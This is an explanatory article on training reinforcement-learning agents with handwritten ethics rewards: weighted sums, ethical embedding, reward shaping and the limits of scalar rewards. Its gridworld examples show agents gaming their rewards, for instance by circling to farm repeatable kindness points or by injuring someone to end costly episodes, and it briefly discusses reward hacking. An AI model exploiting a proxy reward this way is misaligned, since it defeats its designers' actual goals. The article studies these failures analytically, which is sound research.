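# Training reinforcement-learning agents to be ethical with handwritten ethics rewards, and the limits of the approach

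## How an ethics reward is added to a task reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after each step, instead of specifying how to do the job. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total of these numbers. Researchers have trained programs this way to play games at a superhuman level and to control robots.

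The agent learns to do whatever increases its reward. If a delivery robot earns points only for arriving quickly, a pedestrian in its path affects the training only as an obstacle that may slow the robot down. One way to change this is to write a second reward, called the ethics reward, and add it to the reward for the assigned job, called the task reward. The ethics reward subtracts points for wrong acts, such as harming someone, or gives points for good ones, such as helping.

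The method belongs to machine ethics, which *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes as the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. The paper sets aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and focuses on how to get artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. An ethics reward suits this aim because it can change what an agent does whether or not the agent understands why an act is wrong.

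### Agents, rewards and returns

Suppose a robot has to get from a start cell to a goal cell in a gridworld, a small simulated map that it crosses one cell at a time. It gets a reward of 20 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, so shorter routes earn a higher total. The short route takes 4 steps, and on the second the robot enters an occupied cell and knocks someone down. The detour takes 8 steps and harms nobody. It branches off at the start, so after one step along the short route, the robot can only continue into the occupied cell or turn back.

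At every step the agent observes the state of its environment (here, the cell it stands in) and takes an action (a move to a neighbouring cell). The environment then enters a new state and the agent receives a reward. One run from the start to the goal is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The short route has a return of 20 − 4 = 16 and the detour 20 − 8 = 12. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. When chance plays a part, the best policy is the one with the highest average return, called the expected return. With the task reward alone, the best policy here sends the robot along the short route, through the person.

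Some tasks have no natural end, and there a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. Designers therefore often count later rewards for less, which is called discounting. They choose a number γ between 0 and 1 and define the return as

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after the first counts for about a third of its undiscounted value. The gridworld example uses γ = 1, which means no discounting.

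The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward that depends only on the current step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the designer has to store any relevant history in the state. For example, if the robot should treat a person differently after promising to wait for them, the state must include the promise as well as the robot's position. Otherwise, neither the reward nor the policy can take the promise into account.

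### Q-learning

Q-learning is one of the simplest algorithms for finding a good policy, and it doesn't need a model of the environment. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry is an estimate of the return the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible afterwards. Once the estimates are right, the agent can simply take the action with the largest entry in each state.

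After each step the agent corrects one entry. If it took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

where the maximum runs over all actions b available in the new state. The bracket holds a fresh estimate: the reward just received, plus the best the agent currently expects from where it now stands. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the fresh one.

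In the gridworld, suppose α is 0.5 and every entry starts at 0. The move into the goal earns 20 minus a step penalty of 1, so its reward is 19, and the episode ends there, so no future reward is added. The first time the robot makes this move, the entry rises from 0 to 9.5. The second time it rises to 14.25, and with repetition it approaches 19. The entry for the move before it then approaches 18, since that move has a reward of −1 and leads to a cell worth 19. The value of the goal spreads backwards like this, one cell at a time, until it reaches the start. There the entry for the short route settles at 16 and the entry for the detour at 12, which equal the returns of the two routes.

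Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A fixed α of 0.5 doesn't meet the learning-rate condition, but the table still converges if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Their main proof assumes discounting, but they sketch an extension to tasks with γ = 1 in which the agent is certain to end up in a goal state whatever it does. A robot that can pace back and forth forever doesn't strictly meet that requirement, though pacing is a poor choice when each step has a reward of −1.

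An agent that must try every action must also try the wrong ones. The robot learns the penalty for entering the occupied cell by entering it. To keep trying all actions, agents usually follow the best entry most of the time and otherwise pick at random, so they keep committing violations (events that the designer's rule counts as wrong) during training. These violations hurt nobody in a simulation, but they would hurt people on a street.

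A table also becomes useless once there are too many states to list. The usual substitute is a neural network, which takes a description of the state and outputs an estimate for each action. A network lets an agent use its experience of other states to act in one it has never met (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023, *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*). The convergence proof covers only the table, however, and Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. Other algorithms learn a policy directly, as a probability for each action. All these algorithms take in a single number after each step, so a designer can easily try an ethics reward by changing that number without changing the algorithm.

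### The combined reward

The usual formula is

r = r_task + w × r_ethics

where w is the ethics weight, the number that multiplies the ethics reward before the two are added. The result is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation. A return is itself a sum of rewards, so it splits in the same way, into the task return plus w times the ethics return.

If the ethics reward in the gridworld is −1 for entering the occupied cell and 0 everywhere else, the weight is the size of the penalty.

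| Ethics weight | Return, short route | Return, detour | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12 | short route |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | short route |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | tie |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | detour |

In the row for a weight of 3, the agent learns to knock someone over even though its reward penalizes doing so. This isn't a bug, and more training won't help, because the harmful shortcut earns a total of 13 and the detour earns 12. The detour's extra steps reduce its reward by 4, so it earns more than the shortcut only when the weight is above 4. On a map with two routes, subtraction is enough to find the smallest sufficient weight, but larger tasks need some theory.

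Q-learning also cannot distinguish the two rewards, because its update rule receives only their sum. With a weight of 5, entering the occupied cell gives a reward of −6, which is the usual −1 for a step plus −5 for injuring someone. The injury therefore counts as much as five extra steps through an empty corridor.

So whether a weight is large enough depends on the rest of the task. Raising the goal reward from 20 to 200 makes no difference here, since both routes reach the goal and both gain 180. But if a wall is moved so that the detour takes 10 steps, the detour's return drops to 10 while the short route's stays at 11, and the penalty of 5 no longer protects the pedestrian. Discounting can have the same effect. On the original map with γ = 0.9, the task return is about 11.1 for the short route and 3.9 for the detour, because the goal reward is discounted more on the longer route. The penalty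 falls on the second step and so counts for 4.5, which leaves the harmful route with 6.6, still more than the detour.

A penalty of 5 can also fail on the original map with no discounting. It makes the harmless route best from the start cell, but not from the next cell along the short route, where the robot might end up after a random exploratory move or a push. From there, going on through the person returns 12, because the rest of the way is worth 18 and the step and the penalty take away 6. Turning back returns 11, because the robot loses 1 for the step back and still has the whole detour to walk. The robot therefore goes on through the person, and the penalty would have to exceed 6 to make turning back the better choice from that cell.

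### What the designer decides by hand

The formula looks compact because it hides most of the work. Before training can begin, somebody has to settle at least the following.

- Which events count. Knocking a person down is an obvious entry. Blocking a wheelchair ramp, frightening a child or leaving someone on the floor who needs help are less obvious, and an event that the designer leaves out costs the agent nothing. Tennant and colleagues point out that a general definition of "harm" for an open-ended robot remains a great challenge, because harm takes such different forms in different environments.

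- How the program detects them. A gridworld simulator simply knows which cells have people in them. A robot outside the simulator needs a sensor or a trained classifier, and the reward then follows the detector. An injury that it misses is free, and a false alarm costs as much as a real injury.

- The sign and size of each reward. The designer can punish harm or pay for help, and the two aren't mirror images. Suppose each act of help pays 5 and the robot can step away and come back to help again. Two steps cost 2, so every round earns a net 3, and a robot with unlimited time does better by circling than by ever reaching the goal. Where several kinds of event count, their relative sizes also set a rate of exchange. With −1 for a broken vase and −10 for an injury, eleven broken vases are worse than one injury.

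- The ethics weight. With only one kind of violation, the weight and the size of the penalty do the same job: a penalty of 5 with a weight of 1 equals a penalty of 1 with a weight of 5. With several kinds, the sizes rank the violations against each other and the weight converts the whole ranking into task points.

- Whether a violation ends the episode. Ending it can be a severe punishment in itself. If the episode stopped at the occupied cell, the robot would lose the 20 it was about to earn, and the short route would return −2 even without a penalty. But stopping can also be a favour. Let the goal pay only 3 and let the penalty be 2. The detour then returns −5, while walking into the person returns −4 and puts an end to the step costs. The best policy is to injure someone, because that is the cheapest way out.

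These decisions interact, as the last case shows, so a designer who gets four of them right can still produce the wrong policy. The designer also cannot check the choices against a correct answer, as one can check a classifier against labelled pictures. Tennant and colleagues note that clearly labelled examples of moral behaviour are often impossible to get, because people dispute moral values and judgements of an agent's conduct vary with the judge, the time and the context.

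### Rules from above and behaviour from experience

Before anyone ran these experiments, Allen, Smit and Wallach had divided the strategies for machine ethics into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ones in *Artificial Morality* (2005), and later surveys adopted the division. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a top-down designer assumes that people already know enough about the subject and that the work is to translate this knowledge into a program. The knowledge might be a principle from moral philosophy, such as Kant's categorical imperative or Aquinas's doctrine of double effect, which are the examples given in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023). A bottom-up designer lets the machine learn how to behave from labelled cases or by trial and error.

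Rules don't cover every situation, and they can contradict one another. Tennant and colleagues recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands still because every move would bring it closer to breaking one of its laws, which puts its human colleagues in danger. Learned behaviour adapts better, but it comes without guarantees and takes a lot of experience to produce.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* lists reinforcement learning among the bottom-up technologies, which is a fair description of how the agent gets its policy. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) also considers where the reward function comes from, and so classes a system with a handwritten ethics reward as a hybrid. A person decides, top-down, that injuring someone is bad and how bad it is, and the agent learns from experience how to reach its goal when injuries are penalized by that amount. Tennant and colleagues agree, placing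 hand-defined moral rewards in the middle of a continuum from fixed rules to fully learned values. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman had made an early case for reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical agents in 2016.

In a sense, adding the rewards together solves Asimov's problem of deadlock between conflicting rules. The designer has already given everything a numerical value, so the sums always either rank the agent's options or produce a tie, which the program can break at random. An agent facing two conflicting penalties therefore takes the smaller one.

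Tennant and colleagues also argue that a custom reward can reduce reward hacking, which they define as an agent scoring well on a proxy for the designer's goal without achieving the goal. They reason that a handwritten reward encodes the moral value more directly than one inferred from data. That seems right up to a point, and anyone can read a handwritten reward and object to it. But a list of penalised events is also a proxy. The circling helper and the robot that injures someone to end its shift both result from rewards that a sensible person might write on a first attempt.

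Handwritten ethics rewards also share a weakness of top-down approaches. Allen, Wallach and Smit warned in 2006 that a machine built on moral constraints would have only a "bounded morality", behaving inoffensively as long as the situations it met fitted its designers' predictions. A list of penalised events has the same limit, and experience doesn't extend the list. An agent can learn many routes around the occupied cell without learning that a kind of harm nobody listed is also bad.

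*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that work on reinforcement learning in machine ethics had grown since 2020, with a peak in 2023, and that the trend was to train agents without any specific moral theory. Early machine ethics had mostly built systems on such theories. In many of the newer systems, then, the ethical knowledge built in by the designer is a judgement about one scenario.

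### Learned rewards and outright bans

Some ethics rewards are derived from human data instead of written by hand. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes a method that combines records of human behaviour into a single policy, then adds an ethics reward to the task reward when that policy marks the agent's move as ethically relevant. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a whole reward function from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, people rank a model's outputs and the rankings serve as the training signal. All three methods are appealing because nobody has to define harm in advance. Tennant and colleagues cite language models that became less toxic although no one had written down what counts as toxic in every possible sentence. However, the moral content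 depends on whose behaviour or rankings went into the data, and people can't read it directly as they can read a handwritten rule like "−5 for entering this cell". Constitutional AI, a method for language models, falls between handwritten and data-derived rewards because people write the principles and other models apply them to judge the outputs.

A designer can also forbid actions outright. Tennant and colleagues describe a normative supervisor, a program that checks the agent's possible actions against a set of norms and passes on only those that comply. In the gridworld, it would delete the move into the occupied cell. The robot would then take the detour whether it added 4 steps or 400, and it would never injure anyone while learning. Allen, Wallach and Smit distinguish between hard constraints, which a machine must never violate, and soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other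 goals. A finite penalty is a soft constraint because enough task reward can outweigh it. When no available action complies fully with the norms, the supervisor falls back on a relaxed set of permissible actions so that the agent can still act.

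## Theory: when a weighted sum makes ethical behaviour optimal

The gridworld robot knocked the person down whenever the detour would have lost it more reward than the penalty. On any one map, a harmful route can save only a limited amount of reward, so the designer can make harm suboptimal there by setting the penalty above that limit. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) builds a theorem and an algorithm on this idea. The procedure, called ethical embedding, combines separate task and ethics rewards into a weighted sum under which the best policy is ethical. Other researchers had already trained agents on weighted sums of this kind, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues knew of no proof that such an agent would learn to behave ethically.

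### Separate rewards and the policy they should produce

The method starts from a multi-objective Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process except that the agent receives several rewards after each step instead of one. One is the task reward, called the individual reward. The ethics reward has two parts. The normative part is zero or negative and punishes the agent for breaking norms, and the evaluative part is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts.

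The second part is there because some acts, such as giving to charity, are good without being obligatory. Philosophers call these acts supererogatory. Omitting them breaks no rule, so a list of penalties cannot encourage them. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) worked out how to turn a moral value, such as civility, into numbers. They define a moral value as a set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges an action, together with a function that rates actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly for it). The agent loses 1 point for each norm it breaks, either by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something obligatory that it could have done. It earns a praiseworthy action's rating by performing that action. Blameworthy actions that no norm forbids get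 0, because they did not want to narrow the agent's choices further. Since breaking any norm carries the same penalty, causing an injury is penalised no more than littering unless the designer lists several norms against causing injury.

V₀, V_N and V_E are the expected returns from the task, normative and evaluative rewards. A policy is ethical if it reaches the highest possible V_N and the highest possible V_E. The target is an ethical-optimal policy, which has the highest V₀ of all ethical policies. In the gridworld, a robot that wanders harmlessly and one that takes the detour are both ethical, but only the second is ethical-optimal. The 2022 definition is slightly stricter because it requires V_N to be exactly 0, which means no violations.

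Everything that follows assumes that at least one ethical policy exists. The paper compares this condition to the principle that "ought implies can". It requires a single policy to have both the fewest norm violations and the most praise. Suppose a lost child stands on the far side of the occupied cell, helping the child earns a reward of 3, and injuring the person in the way incurs a penalty of 1. The policy with the most praise injures the person to reach the child, so it doesn't have the fewest violations. Therefore no policy is ethical in this example, and the theorem doesn't apply. A larger ethics weight then strengthens the incentive to injure the person, because it multiplies a net ethics return of +2.

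Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that splitting the ethics reward into two parts prevents an agent from collecting praise while disregarding norms. But their final formula adds the two parts with equal weight, so the split protects the norms only where the condition holds. The 2022 article assumes that a value's norms never contradict each other, and sets genuine moral dilemmas aside.

### How large the weight must be

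Let T* and E* be the task return and the ethics return of the ethical-optimal policy, where the ethics return is the sum of V_N and V_E. Let T and E be the returns of some rival policy that isn't ethical. The rival has a lower ethics return, so E* − E is positive. With an ethics weight w, the ethical-optimal policy beats this rival if

T* + wE* > T + wE

Moving the task returns to one side and the ethics returns to the other gives w(E* − E) > T − T*, and therefore

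w > (T − T*) / (E* − E)

For every rival policy, the weight must exceed the task return the rival gains divided by the ethics return it loses. On the opening map, the short route gains 16 − 12 = 4 in task return and loses 1 in ethics return, so the weight must exceed 4, as the table of weights showed. If a rival is also worse at the task, the ratio is negative and any positive weight is enough.

To choose one weight that works against every rival policy, the designer needs a largest ratio, which exists if the number of rivals is finite. A map with 10 cells and 4 moves in each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies that always take the same action in the same cell. Policies that act at random add infinitely many more, but they don't raise the required weight. For example, a robot that tosses a coin between the short route and the detour gains 2 points on average and loses half a point of ethics return,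 so the ratio is still 2 / ½ = 4.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar give the full proof in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the 2021 paper. If an unethical policy is still the best one at some weight, a large enough increase in the weight makes it worse than an ethical policy, and further increases never reverse this. They take the unethical policy that needs the largest increase. Once the weight is high enough to make that policy worse than an ethical one, no unethical policy can be best.

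The argument fails when the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose a robot can cut a corner by any distance d, which saves d points of time and causes d² points of discomfort to someone standing there. The ratio of time saved to discomfort is 1/d, which grows without limit as d shrinks. Whatever weight w the designer gives the discomfort, the best policy cuts the corner by 1/(2w), so it always causes some discomfort. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, whereas real robots usually steer and accelerate continuously.

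Small risks also require a larger weight. If a route saves 4 points and injures someone on one trip in a hundred, its expected ethics loss is 0.01, so the weight must exceed 400 to rule it out. The weight has to rule out such routes because an ethical policy, by definition, never takes an avoidable risk of a violation to save time.

### Finding the smallest sufficient weight

The designer doesn't have to check a million ratios one by one, because each policy's total return, T + wE, is a straight line when plotted against w. On the opening map, the line for the short route is 16 − w, and the line for the detour is flat at 12. The best policy at a given weight is the one whose line is highest there. Most policies don't have the highest line at any weight, so the designer can ignore them. The remaining policies form the convex hull.

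The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the part of the convex hull that belongs to positive ethics weights. The authors adapt Convex Hull Value Iteration, a method that Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008.
2. Pick the policy on the hull with the highest ethics return. This is the ethical-optimal one.
3. Find the weight at which its line crosses the line of the policy with the second-highest ethics return on the hull. Any larger weight is sufficient.

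The third step only has to compare the two steepest lines on the hull. The highest line gets steeper as the weight grows, so the last change in which line is highest is between those two. The first step takes most of the computing time. If n policies are on the hull, it takes on the order of n log n times as long as solving the same task with a single reward.

The minimum weight also depends on the states from which the inequality must hold. The conference paper requires it to hold from every state, while the workshop version includes only states in which an episode can begin. On the opening map, the weight must be above 6 to satisfy the conference paper's condition, but only above 4 for the workshop version's. The designer needs the higher weight if the robot might slip or get pushed onto the short route.

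Value iteration computes returns from the transition probabilities, so the designer needs a complete model of the environment, which Q-learning does not require. Designers without such a model usually tune the weight by trial and error. A designer who has one gets the ethical-optimal policy as a by-product of the second step and could install it directly in the robot. The goal, however, is to build an environment in which any agent that learns the best policy learns an ethical one. The designer looks for the smallest weight in order to change the agent's original learning problem as little as possible.

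### The Public Civility Game

The test environment is a small grid called the Public Civility Game. Two agents walk to their destinations, and the one on the left finds garbage blocking its way. It can move forward, left or right, or push the garbage in any of those directions. Pushing the garbage aside is quick but may hit the agent on the right, while taking it to a bin takes longer. Only the left agent learns. The other follows a fixed rule and walks forward, except that it stands still on the first step with probability one half.

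The task reward is 20 at the destination and −1 otherwise. The ethics reward in the conference paper is −10 for hitting the other agent with the garbage and +10 for pushing the garbage into the bin. Three policies are on the convex hull.

| Policy | Task return | Ethics return | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: pushes the garbage away regardless | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
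| Regimented: avoids hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The unethical policy earns 4.08 more individual reward than the ethical policy but 12.4 less ethics reward, a ratio of about 0.33. The regimented policy, which litters without hurting anybody, earns 1.68 more individual reward and 2.4 less ethics reward, a ratio of 0.7. The higher ratio determines the weight needed to make the ethical policy optimal. A weight of 0.3 would already stop the agent from hitting its neighbour, but making it use the bin takes a weight above 0.7.

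The returns are small because the agent discounts heavily. The workshop version gives γ = 0.7, at which the three task returns match arrivals on the fourth, fifth and sixth moves. The bin gives a reward of 10, but its discounted value is only 2.4 because it comes on the fifth move. Without discounting, the ethical policy would lose 1 point of task return and gain 10 points of ethics return, so any weight above 0.1 would make it optimal among these three policies.

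Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then set the weight to 0.71 and trained the agent with Q-learning for 5,000 iterations. It learned to take the garbage to the bin on its way to the destination, and its returns settled at the predicted 0.59 and 2.4 in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The researchers say the result could not have been different, and they call the game far from realistic. The experiment checks that the program does what the theorem predicts in an environment small enough to solve exactly.

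The 2022 article uses ethics rewards of −1 and +1 instead of −10 and +10, so the weight must exceed 7 instead of 0.7. This doesn't affect the agent, because 7 × 1 and 0.7 × 10 both equal 7 task points. However, the section on learning still gives a weight of 0.71, presumably left over from the earlier version. According to the article's table, the unethical policy is best when that weight is combined with the smaller rewards.

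A weight just above the minimum also leaves little room for error. With the conference paper's rewards and a weight of 0.71, the ethical policy has a return of about 2.29 and the regimented one 2.27, so an agent whose estimates are off by a few hundredths could still end up littering. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the guarantee takes effect only once the agent has learned a policy close enough to the optimal one. A weight of 2 raises the ethical policy's return to 5.39 and leaves the regimented one's at 2.27, so a designer who doesn't trust the learning algorithm has good reason to choose a weight well above the minimum.

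### A sufficient weight belongs to one map

A longer detour needs a larger penalty, as the example of the moved wall showed. If the detour on the opening map takes 14 steps instead of 8, its return falls to 20 − 14 = 6 while the short route's task return stays at 16, so the penalty must exceed 10.

Without the detour, the only route to the goal crosses the occupied cell. If every episode ends after 20 steps and the penalty is 50, going through the person returns 16 − 50 = −34, while standing still for the whole episode returns −20, so the best policy is to stand still. This holds for any penalty above 36, but with a penalty below 36 the robot injures the person.

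The theorem also holds in this case. Standing still harms nobody, and no harmless policy has a higher task return, so standing still is ethical-optimal by definition. The designer probably wanted the robot to ask the person to step aside, but no weight can produce that behaviour if asking isn't among the robot's actions.

A designer who doesn't know the exact map can sometimes use a looser bound. If the shortest route takes at least 4 steps and episodes end after 20, task returns lie between −20 and 16, so a harmful policy can gain at most 36 points of task return over an ethical one. If every harmful policy also loses at least 1 point of ethics return, a weight above 36 is enough on all such maps, however long the detour. The second assumption is more likely to fail, because a route that injures someone on one trip in a hundred loses only 0.01 points, and the weight would then have to exceed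 3,600.

The guarantee also covers only the norm as the designer wrote it. Suppose the reward function penalises entering the cell where a person stood when the designer drew the map. If the person moves one cell over, the ethical-optimal policy still avoids the original cell and may run into the person. The theorem therefore guarantees that the best policy follows the written norms on the modelled map, provided that a policy satisfying the condition exists. It does not guarantee that the norms are right or that the environment outside the simulator will match the map.

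### Why potential-based shaping can't do the job

Designers also add rewards to help an agent learn faster, which is called reward shaping. A robot that gets points only at the goal may wander for a long time before finding it, and small rewards for progress can guide it there. But shaping can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned points while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away.

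Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to every step from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the agent receives the change in potential at each step. Over an episode the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If all final states have potential 0, the added rewards sum to −Φ(start) whatever path the agent takes. The total is the same with discounting, because the factor γ in front of Φ(s′) makes the terms cancel again. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes which policies are best in some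 task.

An ethics reward is supposed to change which policy is best, so it cannot be a potential-based shaping reward. If the occupied cell on the opening map has a potential of −5 and every other cell has a potential of 0, the robot loses 5 points when it enters the occupied cell and gets them back when it leaves. The short route still returns 16 and the detour 12, so the robot keeps knocking people over.

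A designer who gives up the potential-based form also loses its protection against loops. Potential-based rewards always add up to zero around a closed loop when γ = 1, but ethics rewards need not, which is why the circling helper could keep earning reward forever. If a repeatable kindness earns 3 points and takes 2 steps at a penalty of 1 point each, every round is worth 1 point. Discounting doesn't necessarily help. With γ = 0.9 and the reward given on the second step of each round, repeating the kindness forever from the start cell is worth about 4.2, more than the 3.9 or so for the original 8-step detour. Once a penalty has ruled out the short route, the robot therefore keeps repeating the kindness and never goes to the goal.

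Ethical embedding does not prevent such loops, because its definition of an ethical policy requires the highest possible return from praiseworthy acts. In this example the ethical-optimal policy is the endless loop, and a larger weight only strengthens the preference for it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede in a footnote that their definition of ethical behaviour may seem too restrictive, but say the theoretical guarantees require it. A designer can avoid the loop by rewarding each kindness only once, but the state must then record which kindnesses the robot has already done. Potential-based shaping is still useful alongside an ethics reward, because it can guide a robot towards the detour during training without undoing the effect of the penalty.

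### Several values and several agents

With more than one moral value, the designer has to choose the weights together, because changing one weight can break the guarantee for another value. Suppose a self-driving car should put safety before comfort and comfort before a quick arrival, and time has a weight of 1. A rival policy endangers one pedestrian, which loses 1 point of safety, but it avoids 2 bumps and gains 4 points for time. For the safe policy to score higher, the safety weight must exceed 4 plus twice the comfort weight. That means more than 14 if the comfort weight is 5, and more than 24 if the designer later raises the comfort weight to 10.

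Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) took up this problem in a workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. Their later journal article, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), combines multi-objective reinforcement learning with linear programming, a standard technique for problems whose conditions are all linear inequalities, like the ones above. The example is an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement means reaching the destination and is the task objective. The vehicle learns different behaviour depending on how the designer orders the values. The article also uses a synthetic environment to measure how much computation the guarantee requires as the number of values grows.

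Other learning agents also complicate the inequality, because the gain from a rival policy now depends on what the other agents do. If a second robot blocks the 8-step detour for 6 steps, the first robot needs 14 steps to get around the person, and the sufficient penalty rises from 4 to 10, as it did when the detour was longer. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) therefore first computes an ethical equilibrium, then a weight intended to make the agents learn it while they pursue their own objectives. An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. The paper illustrates the process with a game in which agents gather apples.

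### Weights learned from preferences

In all this work the designer decides which values come first, and the weights follow from that decision. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the weights from comparisons. Each member of a group looks at pairs of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did, and judges which one serves each value better and which one is preferable overall. The algorithm learns a reward for each value from the first kind of judgement and weights from the second, and it sorts people with similar weights into clusters. It then trains a policy for each cluster and collects further comparisons of the resulting behaviour.

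The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated people, whose weights the researchers had chosen. In one environment, firefighters balance professionalism against getting close to danger to save lives, and in the other, a car balances achievement, safety and comfort. On comparisons held back from training, the learned weights agreed with the simulated people about 97% of the time in the first environment and 91% in the second, compared with 92% and 89% for an earlier preference-based algorithm. But the learned policies were less exact. In the firefighter environment, only 47% of the cluster weights led to an efficient policy, meaning that no other policy could do better on one value without doing worse on another.

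The algorithm recovered the weights well, but the simulated people judged trajectories by a weighted sum, as the algorithm assumes, and real people may not. The researchers leave value systems that are non-linear or depend on context to future work.

Learned weights also serve a different purpose from those in ethical embedding, because they describe how people trade values against each other and may be too small to prevent a violation. The algorithm uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory over another depends on the difference between their returns. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Suppose that 88% of people prefer the 8-step detour on the opening map to the route through the person. The model then gives the detour a return 2 points higher, which corresponds to an ethics weight of 6. On the map with the 14-step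 detour, the same weight gives the short route a return of 10 and the detour 6, so a robot trained with it would injure the person. Some of those people might have rejected the harmful route however long the detour was, but no finite weight can express that view for detours of every length.

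## Theory: moral requirements that a summed reward cannot express

If a map has a harmless route, a designer who knows the map can find an ethics weight that keeps the robot away from the person. For some other moral requirements, no weight works, however well the designer knows the map. This may be because the rewards are summed, because the state lacks necessary information, or because the designer did not list every harm.

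### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose a hospital robot earns task reward for delivering medicine and ethics reward for stopping to help patients. If it spends the whole shift on deliveries, its task return is 10 and its ethics return is 0, written (10, 0). A shift spent entirely on patients gives (0, 10). Doing some of both gives only (4, 4), because switching between the jobs takes time. The designer still wants the robot to do some of both.

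With an ethics weight w, that policy has a total return of 4 + 4w. It beats the delivery policy's 10 only if w is above 1.5 and the helping policy's 10w only if w is below about 0.67, so no weight lets it beat both.

| Ethics weight | Only deliveries | Some of both | Only helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

The compromise never has the highest total, so it isn't on the convex hull. Ethical embedding avoids this problem because the designer uses it to get the highest possible ethics return, which a large enough weight always achieves. The problem arises only when a designer wants some ethics return but not the maximum.

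Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argued in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that designers of AI systems should expect to need such trade-offs. The many ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. Vamplew and colleagues therefore recommended keeping a separate score for each factor and choosing between actions with a rule that need not be linear, instead of maximising a single expected total.

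Several non-linear rules select the compromise in the hospital. One scores each policy by the lower of its two returns, which gives the compromise 4 and the other two policies 0. Another picks the policy with the highest task return among those with an ethics return of at least 4. A rule that gives ethics strict priority and uses the task return only to break ties selects (0, 10) over the compromise, (4, 4), because it has the higher ethics return. This rule selects the compromise only if the designer caps the ethics return at 4, so that the two policies tie on ethics and the task return decides.

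A single reward generally can't imitate these rules, as Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a single reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also produces that order. Strict priorities, thresholds and the lower-of-two rule therefore have no equivalent single reward, except in degenerate cases, such as when the same return is always the lower one. The lower-of-two rule gives some intuition for this result. Under that rule, the robot should do whichever job it has neglected so far, which depends on its past, but a reward that depends only on the current step always has an optimal policy that ignores the past. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that John Harsanyi proved in economics in 1955, which says that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its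 members' utilities if the group is indifferent whenever every member is.

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, so a designer who cares only about the best policy has more freedom. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. For example, the designer could give 1 point for every step that agrees with the chosen policy and 0 for every other step. But then the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves the agent nothing to work out. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

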